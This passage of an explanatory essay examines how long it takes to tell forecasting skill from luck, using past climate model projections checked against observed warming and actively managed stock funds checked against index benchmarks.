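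variance of the trend ≈ 12σ² ÷ n³

Take σ as 0.1°C. The two projections differ by 0.005°C a year, and for that to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.0025. Then n³ is 12 × 0.1² ÷ 0.0025², or 19,200, and n is about 27 years. Li, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, give a general version:

years ≈ 3.6 × (noise ÷ trend)^(2/3)

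Here the "trend" is the gap between the two projected rates. Because of the n³ term, small differences take less extra time to detect than they do in fund management. Halving the gap raises the wait from 27 years to 42, whereas halving a manager's information ratio quadruples the wait.

Showing that the world is warming at all takes much less time, about 11 years by the formula if the rate is 0.2°C a decade. In a dispute over how soon IPCC projections could be compared with observations, Stefan (2008) argued in *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* that eight years was too short and 17 was enough. With the noise assumed here, the margin of error on the trend is about 0.31°C a decade after eight years and 0.10°C after 17. Seventeen years would therefore be enough to detect the warming, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.20°C a decade from 0.25°C.

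A warm ocean stays warm for a while, so successive years are not independent. Weatherhead and colleagues show that if the correlation between one year's noise and the next year's is φ, the time needed to detect a trend grows by a factor of about ((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))^(1/3).

| Correlation between successive years | Years until the gap is two standard errors | Years for a 90% chance of detecting it |
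|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 54 |

They estimate that a change of instrument or a volcanic eruption can add another 50% or more. All these figures also assume that emissions and other forcings follow the path used in the two models. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Naturally Trendy*, add that the significance of a trend depends on subjective assumptions about the random process behind the noise.

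Ecologists can use the same formula. If a yearly bird count scatters by 20% around its trend and the population is falling by 1% a year, the noise is again 20 times the yearly effect. It therefore takes 27 years to tell the decline from no change, and by then about a quarter of the birds are gone.

### When warming emerges from the noise

Climate scientists call the date at which they can distinguish a trend from natural variability its time of emergence. Li and colleagues tested their method of estimating this date on 30 runs of a single climate model with the same forcing, so the runs differed only in internal variability. Its dates were close to those after which at least 29 of the 30 runs showed warming. For winters near London, where the yearly noise was 0.6°C, the trend took 41 years from 1970 to emerge. It took longer in central Siberia, where the noise was 2°C, and less time near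 Jakarta, where it was 0.2°C. Hawkins's *Time of emergence of climate signals* reports a similar pattern across a set of climate models, in which warming emerged several decades sooner in low latitudes than in mid-latitudes.

*Early and widespread emergence of regional warming is robust to observational and model uncertainty* (Shaw and Lenssen, 2025) compared observed temperature trends with those that arise by chance in simulations of the climate before industrialisation. Warming had emerged from this chance variation over more than half of the world's land by 2000 and more than 90% by 2020. Allowing for errors in the temperature records and differences between models delayed the estimated date of emergence by over ten years across three-quarters of the land. Emergence rules out only the benchmark of no warming, so it can't identify which of two models that both predict warming is better.

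A change in the rate of warming is harder to detect, because scientists have to estimate the rates before and after it, and usually its date as well. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) calculated that an increase in the rate beginning in 2010 would have to be at least 84% to be detectable by 2024, 58% by 2030 and 39% by 2040. When they deliberately ignored the correlation between years, their method found several spurious changes after 1970. They added that a smaller change might have occurred without being detectable.

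Reducing the noise also gives an answer sooner. If σ falls by half, the 27-year test takes 17 years. *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) estimates the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun and subtracts them from the temperature record. Before the subtraction, the evidence for acceleration fell short of 95% confidence. Afterwards, it exceeded 98% in all five datasets. In *How robust is our accelerometer*, Lenssen (2026) considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests leave out the uncertainty in the subtraction. The 98% is therefore probably too high. He also looked at climate models over two successive 13-year periods. Their average trend rose from 0.18 to 0.30°C a decade, but the spreads of individual runs overlapped, so acceleration might not be clear yet even if the real climate behaved exactly like the models.

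### How many outcomes a calibration test needs

The IPCC's 2013 assessment, described earlier, treated the models' 90% range as having only about a 66% chance of holding the real temperature. To discover such overconfidence from outcomes alone, one would need enough of them to tell 90% from 66%. If the true rate is 66%, the share of n independent outcomes inside the ranges has a standard deviation of

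√(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ n) ≈ 0.47 ÷ √n

The gap of 0.24 is twice the standard error when n is about 16. Even then, mistakes are fairly common. With a pass mark of 13 out of 16, a well-calibrated forecaster fails about 7% of the time and the overconfident one passes about 15% of the time.

A weather forecaster can collect 16 outcomes in a few weeks. Someone who forecasts the global temperature thirty years ahead would need 480 years to collect 16 from periods that don't overlap. Sixty years of data contain 31 thirty-year periods, but each shares 29 years with the next, and at most two don't overlap. Running more models doesn't add outcomes, because every projection has to be compared with the same observed temperature.

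Science of Doom gives the example of a storm forecast with a 5% chance. If the storm comes, that one event provides almost no evidence about whether 5% was right. After 1,000 such forecasts, the forecaster can check whether storms followed about 50 of them or 200, and correct the odds if needed.

A single outcome can count heavily against a forecast with a narrow range. Stefan's example is a theory that predicts the acceleration of gravity at some place to be 9.84 metres per second squared. A measurement of 9.81 supports the theory if the theory's stated margin is 0.05 and refutes it if the margin is 0.01. A climate modeller who gives a wide temperature range for 2050 is harder to prove wrong, but a temperature within that range is also weaker evidence of skill.

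### Evidence that can replace repetition

Testing a model in many regions at once, like a stock-picker making more bets, adds limited evidence because one El Niño affects temperatures across much of the world. If the errors in 100 regions have an average correlation of 0.3, the regions provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, by the earlier formula. Ecologists who track hundreds of species through one drought have the same problem. Regional data are still useful for checking the pattern of change, such as whether warming emerges earlier in the tropics, which a global average can't show.

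Measuring something less noisy can save more time. In *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation*, Romanzini-Bezerra and Maycock (2024) estimated how soon scientists could tell the effects of deep emission cuts from those of roughly following current commitments. In three climate models, this took at least 20 years using surface temperature, but five to ten using temperature in the middle and upper stratosphere, some 30 to 37 kilometres up. Carbon dioxide cools the air there, and the oceans disturb it far less than they disturb the air near the surface.

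Scientists need physics to know that they should look for the human signal in the stratosphere. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, used modern climate models to work out when that signal would have appeared if accurate monitoring had begun in 1860. Stratospheric cooling would have been identifiable by about 1885. Cooling in the stratosphere and warming below it also help distinguish human influence from a brighter sun, which would tend to warm both layers.

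Physical knowledge also affects how convincing a successful test is, as the share of skilled managers did in the earlier example. Kahn estimates, from admittedly rough inputs, that about 10% of the trading signals found by blind searching work. Requiring a sensible reason before testing raises the estimate to just under 50%. A climate model based on the conservation of energy has a much better reason behind it than most trading rules do, so it needs fewer years of agreement with observations to be credible.

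That credibility extends to some of the model's predictions more than others. Stratospheric cooling is good evidence that modellers have the effect of carbon dioxide right, but it depends little on how clouds near the surface respond to warming. It would hardly help to tell apart Models A and B in the previous section, which have the same greenhouse gas forcing but different values of λ. Directly measuring how much sunlight air pollution reflects, including through its effect on clouds, could tell them apart before the pollution clears.

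## Fifty years of global warming projections compared with what happened

Climate modellers began publishing projections of global temperature around 1970, so scientists can now compare the oldest ones with decades of later measurements, which the modellers could not have tuned their models to match. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a future path of global temperature and the carbon dioxide concentrations it was based on. They found 11 papers containing 14 projections, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports (1990, 1996 and 2001) for a total of 17. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main results because ten years of outcomes were too few to judge it.

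Each of the 17 projections was compared with five temperature records, from its year of publication to 2017 or to the last year it projected. Ten matched the observed rate of warming, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between the projected and observed rates included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

They also gave each projection a skill score against a forecast of no change. They divided the error in the projected trend by the error of a zero trend, without squaring either, and subtracted the result from one. A trend that is 31% too fast or too slow scores 0.69, which was the average for the 17 projections. If the errors were squared, as in the four-decade example in the first section, the same trend would score 0.90.

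The 17 results are far from independent, since most of the periods overlap. The early projections are impressive mainly because they appeared when scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades. A modeller who just followed the recent data in 1970 would have projected no warming.

### Allowing for the wrong emissions

A projection can be wrong because the model responds incorrectly to greenhouse gases or because the modeller misjudged future levels of those gases. Most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by up to 40 parts per million. In eight of the 17 projections, total forcing grew significantly faster or slower than in later estimates of the real forcing.

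To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the growth in human-caused forcing. They then scaled the result to the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre:

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × warming ÷ growth in forcing

If the temperature rises by 0.2°C in a decade while forcing grows by 0.4 watts, the implied response is 1.85°C. They calculated this figure for each projection and for the real world. For the real world, they combined the five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of past forcing. They left out forcing from volcanoes and the sun because a sudden change in forcing does not produce a proportional change in temperature.

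On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations. But the average skill stayed at 0.69, because some projections scored better and others scored worse.

| Projection | Years compared | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
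| Hansen, 1981 (scenario 1) | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988 (Scenario A) | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988 (Scenario B) | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988 (Scenario C) | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

These skill scores have wide uncertainty ranges. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counts as a match on warming per unit of forcing, but its skill score on that measure is 0.51, with a range from −0.11 to 0.94. A projection can therefore count as a match simply because the measurements are too imprecise to rule the model out.

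### Hansen's 1988 projections

James Hansen of NASA published three scenarios in 1988, the year his testimony to the US Congress turned global warming into a public issue. Emissions grew quickly in Scenario A and fell drastically in Scenario C. He described Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

Hansen's Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that governments soon began to restrict. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about a fifth too much for each unit of forcing. Slightly more than half of the excess warming came from the overestimated forcing, and the rest came from the model's response to it.

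That remaining fifth is within the uncertainty, and some of it arises because the model's figures are air temperatures everywhere, whereas the observations use water temperatures over the oceans. In later models this difference makes the trend about 7% larger, and correcting for it would reduce the 21% to about 13%. But Hansen's model had a high climate sensitivity, about 4.2°C compared with the IPCC's 2021 best estimate of 3°C, so the measurements probably don't explain all of the remaining 13%.

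The same division gives a different result for Scenario A. Its skill of 0.38 means about 62% too much warming, and its forcing grew 97% too fast, so its response comes out about 18% too weak. Hansen used the same model for both scenarios, but the oceans delay warming, so when forcing rises very quickly, the temperature falls further behind and the ratio of warming to forcing drops. In Scenario C, forcing stops growing after 2000 while the delayed warming continues, which raises the ratio. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, accepts that the correction does not work well for that scenario. Schmidt was one of the four researchers who scored the projections, and he worked at the NASA institute where Hansen had produced three of the most disputed ones. But the team published its data and code, so critics can redo the scoring.

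RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update each year, now extends the comparison to 2025. Since 1984, when the projections begin, the world has warmed by 0.23°C a decade, compared with 0.35°C in Scenario A, 0.29°C in B and 0.15°C in C. Scenario B therefore warms about 26% too fast. The earlier starting year and the very warm years since 2017 each account for some of the improvement since then.

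### Errors that cancelled

Mitchell's 1970 projection came within about 9% of the observed warming, a skill of 0.91. Its skill on warming per unit of forcing was only 0.41, because the model warmed about 59% too much for each unit. Its forcing must therefore have grown between 30% and 45% too slowly, which offset most of that error.

Mitchell and several other modellers of the 1970s assumed that the surface warms to its final temperature at once, with no delay from the oceans, which made the response too strong. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. These errors offset each other, as in the hypothetical Models A and B earlier. Despite its excellent record up to 2000, Mitchell's model would have overshot by more than half over the next thirty years if given accurate forcing.

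Sawyer's 1972 projection did well on both measures, though Schmidt calls its accuracy somewhat fortuitous. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection did badly on both because their calculation left out an adjustment in the stratosphere and some of the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Stephen Schneider pointed out these faults himself in 1975. A physicist could find them by checking the calculation, though four years of temperatures were too few to reveal them. The projection Schneider published with Starley Thompson in 1981 scored 0.76 and 0.82 on the two measures.

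### What each score is good for

Investors would not accept an adjustment like this from a fund manager who had misjudged interest rates, because they want a return and judging interest rates is part of the manager's job.

The unadjusted score is the right one for a city engineer deciding in 1988 how high to build a wall or how large to make a drain. An engineer who relied on Scenario B would have planned for 54% more warming than occurred, whatever the reason. A government deciding how much to emit should use the adjusted score, because it needs to know how much the temperature will change if it emits less. For that purpose, a climate model shouldn't be marked down because governments later restricted halocarbons.

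The adjustment excludes some scientific errors that should count against a model. It takes the concentrations of gases as given, but these depend on how much carbon the oceans and forests absorb as well as on how much people emit, so the adjusted score leaves out a modeller's errors about absorption. The real forcing is also uncertain, mainly because of air pollution. Climate modellers did at least publish the gas concentrations they assumed along with their temperature projections, so they could not choose an excuse afterwards, as a fund manager could.

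The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., commenting beneath Schmidt's article, took the study as confirmation that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He agreed that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, but he objected that climate scientists had called Hansen's projection and each successive IPCC projection right, even though they differ. The objection is fair insofar as projections can differ noticeably and still all count as "consistent with observations".

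### The dispute over a no-change benchmark

The average skill of 0.69 is relative to a forecast that the temperature will stay the same. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) argued in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* that this benchmark was so accurate that climate models could hardly improve on it. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, specialists in forecasting methods, thought the IPCC had ignored the ordinary rules of their field.

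One study used each year's global temperature from 1850 onwards as the forecast for each of the next hundred years, up to 2007. The average error of these 10,750 forecasts was 0.18°C at twenty years ahead and 0.24°C at fifty. The study concluded that even perfect forecasts would probably have been of little help to policymakers.

Next they tested the IPCC's early projection of 0.3°C of warming per decade. For 1992 to 2008, its total error was 2% smaller than that of a no-change forecast made from the 1991 temperature, and 16% smaller when they restarted both forecasts from each successive year. When they applied the same rate to 1851 to 1975, the errors were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

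The test on the older years has little bearing on the IPCC's projection, because the projection assumed modern emissions. Using the earlier shortcut, in which warming equals forcing divided by λ + γ (1.86), warming of 0.3°C a decade requires forcing to grow by about 0.56 watts per square metre a decade. Growth at that rate from 1851 to 1975 would have added about 7 watts per square metre, roughly twice today's greenhouse gas forcing. Green and colleagues offered the exercise as an illustration of how to validate a forecast, but a validation has to use the inputs the forecast assumed.

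Their test on 1992 to 2008 is fairer. The IPCC's projected warming rate was too high, and over those 17 years it barely beat a forecast of no change. But the period was short, and it began just after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet for a year or two. Over the longer period from 1990 to 2017, Hausfather and colleagues gave the IPCC's 1990 projection a skill score of 0.63, meaning the error in its trend was 37% of the error from assuming no change.

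Green and colleagues also forecast that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. The forecast had failed by 2024, which was about 1.6°C above the pre-industrial level (the 1850 to 1900 average) in ERA5, a European record that combines measurements with a weather model. The year 2008 was cooler than the 2001 to 2020 average, which was about 1.0°C above the pre-industrial level.

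In 2011, Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes, who also study forecasting methods, made a more careful comparison. They tested statistical models, which extend patterns in past temperatures, against forecasts from a climate model at Britain's Hadley Centre over periods of up to about a decade. The statistical models did well, and tests suggested that they captured information missing from the climate model's forecasts. Green and colleagues had rejected climate models, but Fildes and Kourentzes recommended combining the two approaches.

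Their result is believable, but climate models have little advantage in ten-year forecasts. In the toy experiment by Risbey and colleagues described earlier, projections had no skill at first and gained it as the warming built up. Forecasting ten years ahead mostly requires getting internal variability right, and a statistical model that starts from the latest temperatures may do that at least as well as a climate model.

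Over longer periods, a forecast that extends a straight line is harder to beat than one that assumes no change. Global temperature rose by about 0.2°C a decade for about forty years after the 1970s, so a forecaster who extended that trend in 1990 would have comfortably beaten the IPCC's 0.63. In 1970 there was no such trend to extend, and the early modellers had to rely on physics that implied the opposite of the recent trend. A government also can't use an extended line to work out what would happen if emissions halved, and the forecast will be wrong if the rate of warming changes.

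### Warming up to late 2026

The rate of warming has probably changed. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) reports that January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. At the start of November, Hausfather (*State of the climate*, 2026) expected the whole year to finish at about 1.52°C, with a 67% chance of passing 2024 as the warmest on record. That chance varied by temperature record, from under 20% in ERA5 to 97% in another.

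November then reached 2.05°C in ERA5, beating the previous record for any month by 0.27°C and bringing 2026 level with 2024 in that dataset (Hausfather 2026, *The first month above 2C*). Hausfather warns that other datasets may show the month slightly below 2°C. Forecasts like these are easy to check because the odds for 2026 can be scored in January, and a 96% chance that 2027 will be the warmest year can be scored a year later.

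One month is almost no evidence about a climate projection, though. November was 0.59°C above the long-term trend because of an El Niño that is on course to be the strongest ever measured. The trend is at about 1.48°C in ERA5 and, according to Hausfather's fitted curve, is rising by 0.34°C a decade, compared with 0.28°C a decade over the past thirty years. If warming continues at one of these rates, the twenty-year average will reach 2°C between 2043 and 2047.

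Even estimates of the current warming rate depend on the shape fitted to the data. Foster and Rahmstorf removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation from five temperature records, then fitted each record in two ways. A smooth curve gave a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade, while two straight lines meeting around 2013 or 2014 gave 0.34 to 0.42°C. They consider these results incompatible and prefer the second fit, which agrees better with straight lines fitted to ten years at a time.

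The jump in temperature in 2023 was much harder to explain than the warmth of 2026, which has an obvious main cause. Record temperatures in 2023 arrived well before that year's El Niño had peaked. *Super-Duper El Nino and the Bigger Problem* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2023–24 El Niño as only moderate and attributes the growing extremes to accelerating human-made warming. In 2024 Schmidt wrote in *Nature* that climate models could not explain the 2023 anomaly. Lenssen lists several changes missing from the models' scenarios, including the Hunga Tonga eruption of 2022, limits on sulphur in ships' fuel and China's cuts in air pollution. Helge Goessling and colleagues found in 2024 that the Earth had been reflecting a record-low share of sunlight, largely because there were fewer low clouds. Nobody has yet settled how much of the cloud loss came from each of cleaner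 air, internal variability and warming itself. If warming caused most of it, climate sensitivity is probably on the high side.

Cleaner air could account for much of the acceleration since the 2000s. Foster and Rahmstorf cite estimates that human-caused forcing grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s, mainly because air pollution was cooling the planet less. By the same shortcut as before, that would raise the rate of warming from about 0.22 to 0.32°C a decade, close to what happened.

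The two-layer model can match the temperature while missing nearly half the growth in the planet's net energy gain. Under the faster forcing, the model implies that this gain should grow by about 0.24 watts a decade. Hausfather reports a rise from around 0.5 watts in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade, nearly twice the model's rate.

Hausfather compared the last three generations of climate models with observations up to October 2025, in an article that Skeptical Science reposted as *Comparing climate models with observations*. Much of the model output for the years since 1970 is hindcast, but comparing different periods is still informative.

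| Models run around | Compared with observed warming since 1970 | Compared with observed warming in recent years |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about right | too slow for trends starting after about 2003 |
| 2011 | about 10% too fast | too slow over the past 18 years |
| 2020 | about 23% too fast | about right, or slightly slow |

The newest models overestimate warming since 1970 because some of them have very high climate sensitivity. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say whether recent warming has proved them right. The world warmed by about 0.4°C a decade over the past 15 years, but internal variability probably caused part of that, since 2011 had a strong La Niña (the cool counterpart of El Niño) and 2024 had an El Niño.

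Between 1998 and 2012 the world warmed more slowly than most models had projected, and many people spoke of a "hiatus". Part of the gap came from biases in ocean measurements and part from internal variability, and it largely vanished in later years. Observed warming now exceeds the projections of the 2011 generation of models by more than it fell short of them during the hiatus. A 15-year comparison can therefore suggest that models project too much warming or too little, depending on the years chosen.

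The acceleration in warming gives climate models a chance to outperform a straight-line forecast. Among the newest models, those with a plausible transient climate response show warming that speeds up, on average, over the same years as observed warming. If the faster warming lasts into the 2030s, these models will have clearly outperformed a forecast that extended the old trend of 0.2°C per decade. However, the modellers did not foresee every cut in pollution, so anyone scoring the forecasts fairly would again have to state how they treat errors in forcing.

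### The US Energy Department's criticism

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* argued that most climate models produce too much warming at the surface and even more in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had brought together John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write it. The timing mattered because the US government was then proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, as Science Feedback's collection of responses from climate scientists, *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science*, explains. That September, more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a detailed rebuttal accusing the five of using evidence selectively.

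On surface temperature, the criticism is right about the average of the newest models since 1970, but not about the models run in 2004, which matched the warming over that period. It is also out of date for the years since 2000, in which the older generations of models have warmed too slowly. The IPCC dealt with the problem in its 2021 report by using its own assessed range instead of the models' raw average. Spencer (2026), in *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, ranks models by their trends since 1979 against an average of four observational datasets, two of which show warming of about 0.2°C a decade. He reports that the observations have moved up one place since his last ranking, mainly because of 2024.

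The five authors have a better case about the tropical troposphere, where many models show faster warming than satellite records do. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Spencer blames the way models handle rising moist air, which he thinks also explains why their climate sensitivities differ by a factor of three. Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues concluded in 2022 that internal variability and errors in forcing account for part of the gap. Research groups also derive different trends from much the same satellite readings. Even so, the discrepancy has lasted for decades, and accurate projections of global surface temperature do not remove it.

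### Sea level, sea ice and regional trends

In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 1996 report with the satellite record, which began in 1993. The report's middle projection was a rise of nearly 8 centimetres over thirty years, and the sea rose by about 9. But the report underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, so its estimates for the other components together must have been about a centimetre too high. Errors in projecting ice-sheet melt matter more for 2100 than for 2025, because the ice sheets could contribute most of the rise if they melt faster.

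Other IPCC projections of sea level were less accurate. Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave found in 2012 that sea level had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0 for the same period. The 1996 projection is among the better ones, so it should not be treated as representative.

Climate models predicted too little loss of Arctic sea ice, whereas they had erred towards too much surface warming. In 2007 Julienne Stroeve and colleagues reported that September ice had shrunk by 7.8% a decade since 1953, while the models' average was 2.5%. According to RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons*, successive generations of models have since improved from simulating ice that was much too stable to getting it about right. But the builders of the later models had already seen the ice retreat, so the better match is weaker evidence than a correct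 forecast would have been. Arctic ice also varies a good deal from year to year. The 2026 summer minimum only tied for tenth lowest in the satellite record, despite near-record global warmth. Around Antarctica, sea ice spread slightly for several decades while most models had it shrinking, then fell sharply after 2015. Its winter peak in 2026 was the third lowest on record.

There are few old regional forecasts to check, but one of them did well. In 1989 Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan projected that the Northern Hemisphere would warm faster than the Southern Hemisphere. Stouffer and Manabe checked the projection in 2017 and found that the broad pattern had appeared, with the most warming in the far north, more over land than over sea, and little in the ocean around Antarctica.

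Projections of more detailed patterns have been less accurate. In 2025, Isla Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well models reproduce observed regional trends and found serious mismatches alongside the successes. The eastern tropical Pacific has not warmed as most models projected, and the air over many dry regions has not become moister as expected. These errors matter because temperatures in the tropical Pacific influence rainfall on several continents, and drier air makes droughts and fires worse. A farmer in a dry region who relied on the 1990s projections of global temperature could still have prepared for the wrong local climate.

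## The record of fund managers and of published stock-return predictors

Fund managers' performance is measured every year, and researchers have studied such records for more than ninety years. In 1933 the economist Alfred Cowles tested the records of stock-market forecasters and concluded that even the best results were probably due to chance (Ganti 2026, *Measuring the Managers*). Later researchers, with thousands of funds to study, largely agree that most funds leave their investors worse off than the index would have, but they still disagree about how much skill the managers have.

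### Funds against the index

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which maintains the S&P 500 index of large American companies, has published a scorecard called SPIVA since 2002. It reports what percentage of actively managed funds, whose managers pick stocks instead of copying an index, earned less than the index after fees.

| Period | Large-company US funds behind the S&P 500, to end of 2024 | To end of 2025 |
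|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% | 79% |
| 10 years | 84% | 86% |
| 20 years | 92% | 93% |

The 2024 figures are from Ganti, Edwards and colleagues, *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard*. For 2025, the one-year figure is from Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*; the ten-year figure is from Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*; and the twenty-year figure is from the financial writer Sam Ro. In the first half of 2026, 67% of these funds fell behind, even though smaller companies did much better than large ones, so managers could have gained by holding a few of them.

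The treatment of closed funds makes a large difference over twenty years. SPIVA starts with the funds investors could have bought at the beginning of the period and counts any that later closed or merged as failures. Of the 774 large-company funds available at the start of the twenty years to 2024, 67% had closed or merged by the end, 25% survived but fell behind the index, and 8% survived and beat it. Among the survivors alone, 24% beat the index, three times the share of the original 774. SPIVA's rule is slightly harsh, since a few funds may have been ahead when they closed, but ignoring closed funds would mislead investors far more.

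The share of funds that trail the index rises with time mainly because fees are steady and luck averages out. Suppose a manager has no skill, charges 1% a year, and has annual returns that vary around the index's with a standard deviation of 4%. The chance of trailing the index is 60% after one year, 79% after ten and 87% after twenty, not far below the actual shares of funds that do.

Fees are only part of the explanation. Ganti and colleagues found that 78% of large-company funds trailed the index over the ten years to 2025 even before fees, although they had before-fee data for fewer funds. Trading costs still reduce these before-fee returns. Managers also tend to hold less of the very largest companies than the index does, and in some recent years those companies produced much of the index's gain. According to Ganti and colleagues, only 28% of the companies in the S&P 500 beat the index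 in 2024, so a manager who picked a few at random would probably have picked laggards.

S&P has an interest in these results because it earns licence fees from index funds, but other scorecards show similar results. Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026) compares active funds with real index funds, which also have costs, and finds that 38% of active funds survived and outperformed them in 2025. Success rates over ten years are lower. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports 5% for funds that buy large, fast-growing companies and 25.5% for those that buy large, cheaply priced ones.

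The gap in returns is less dramatic than the number of funds that trailed the index. Over the twenty years to 2024, the index returned 10.35% a year, while the average dollar in large-company funds earned 9.09%. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $72,000 in the index and $57,000 in the funds.

### Whether winners keep winning

If some managers are skilled, last year's winners should win again more often than they would by chance. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021. None stayed there for all of the next four years.

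That result is very weak evidence. With no skill at all, each fund would have a one-in-four chance of being in the top quarter each year, so the expected number of survivors is 164 × (1/4)⁴, or 0.6, and luck alone would produce none about half the time. The same test on the top half is a little more informative. Of 334 funds, 4.5% (15 funds) stayed in the top half throughout, compared with 6.25% (21 funds) expected by chance. Luck could easily produce a gap of six funds.

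Over three years the result is the reverse. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Luck would not be a plausible explanation if the 338 funds were independent, but many of them had made the same bet on fast-growing companies. Shares in those companies returned 29% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 16% for cheaply priced companies.

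A bet shared by many fund managers can go wrong quickly. Only 6% of the funds in the top quarter for 2020–2022 were there again for 2023–2025, while 49% of those in the bottom quarter moved to the top quarter. An investor who judged managers on either period alone would have mistaken the effect of the type of share they held for a difference in skill.

### Simulating a world without skill

In 2010 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French published a more careful method for separating luck from skill. They studied about 3,000 American funds from 1984 to 2006.

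First they compared each fund's monthly returns with those of the whole market, of small companies relative to large ones, and of cheap shares relative to expensive ones. In some tests they also included the returns of shares that had recently risen relative to those that had fallen. This comparison removed the return an investor could have earned from a simple mix of such shares. The average monthly return that remained is the fund's alpha.

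Next they subtracted each fund's alpha from its own returns. This left imaginary funds with the same ups and downs as the real ones, but with just enough skill to cover their costs. They drew months at random, with repeats, to build a new history for these funds. Every fund got the same months, so funds that had risen and fallen together still did. They repeated this 10,000 times, calculated each fund's t-statistic each time, and ranked the results. The simulations showed how good the best fund, or the fund at the 90th percentile, would look through luck alone.

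After fees, the real funds did worse at almost every rank than simulated funds whose results differed only by luck. Their t-statistics came close to the simulated ones only among the top few per cent. Before fees, both the best and the worst funds were more extreme than luck could explain, so some managers added value and others destroyed it. True alphas with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted the results for the full sample.

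With that spread, about a fifth of managers would be good enough to cover a fee of 1%, most of them only narrowly. If a manager beats the fee by half a percentage point a year and the results vary by 4% a year, the t-statistic would take 256 years to reach 2. Fama and French thought that if many such managers existed, the many less skilled ones hid them.

In 2006 Robert Kosowski and colleagues found more skill using a similar simulation, concluding that a sizeable minority of managers more than covered their costs. They had drawn random months separately for each fund. Fama and French objected that this did not preserve the way funds' returns move together, and that it biased the results towards finding skill.

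Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu (2022) tested both methods on artificial data with a known number of skilled funds. They found that Kosowski's method often reported skill when there was none, while Fama and French's often missed real skill. The missed skill results from including funds that existed for only a short part of the period. A random draw of months may include very few in which such a fund was open, and so few months can produce a very high t-statistic by chance. These flukes inflate the t-statistics that luck alone appears to produce, so skilled funds do not stand out.

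Success can also hide skill by attracting money. If a manager's ideas earn $4 million a year above the index, a $100 million fund beats the index by 4%. If new investment expands the fund to $1 billion and the ideas still earn $4 million, the gain is 0.4%, less than a typical fee. In 2015 Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore measured skill in dollars instead of percentages. They estimated that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year before fees and that differences between managers lasted for up to ten years.

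A low score after fees shows that the investor didn't profit from the manager's forecasts, and profit is usually all the investor cares about. The forecasts may still contain information, so anyone who wants to know whether share prices are predictable at all has to test the forecasting rules directly.

### Predicting the whole market

Economists have proposed dozens of variables that might predict how much more the whole stock market will return than short-term government debt. A well-known one is the dividend yield, which is companies' dividends divided by their share prices. When it is high, shares are cheap relative to dividends, and future returns might be higher than usual.

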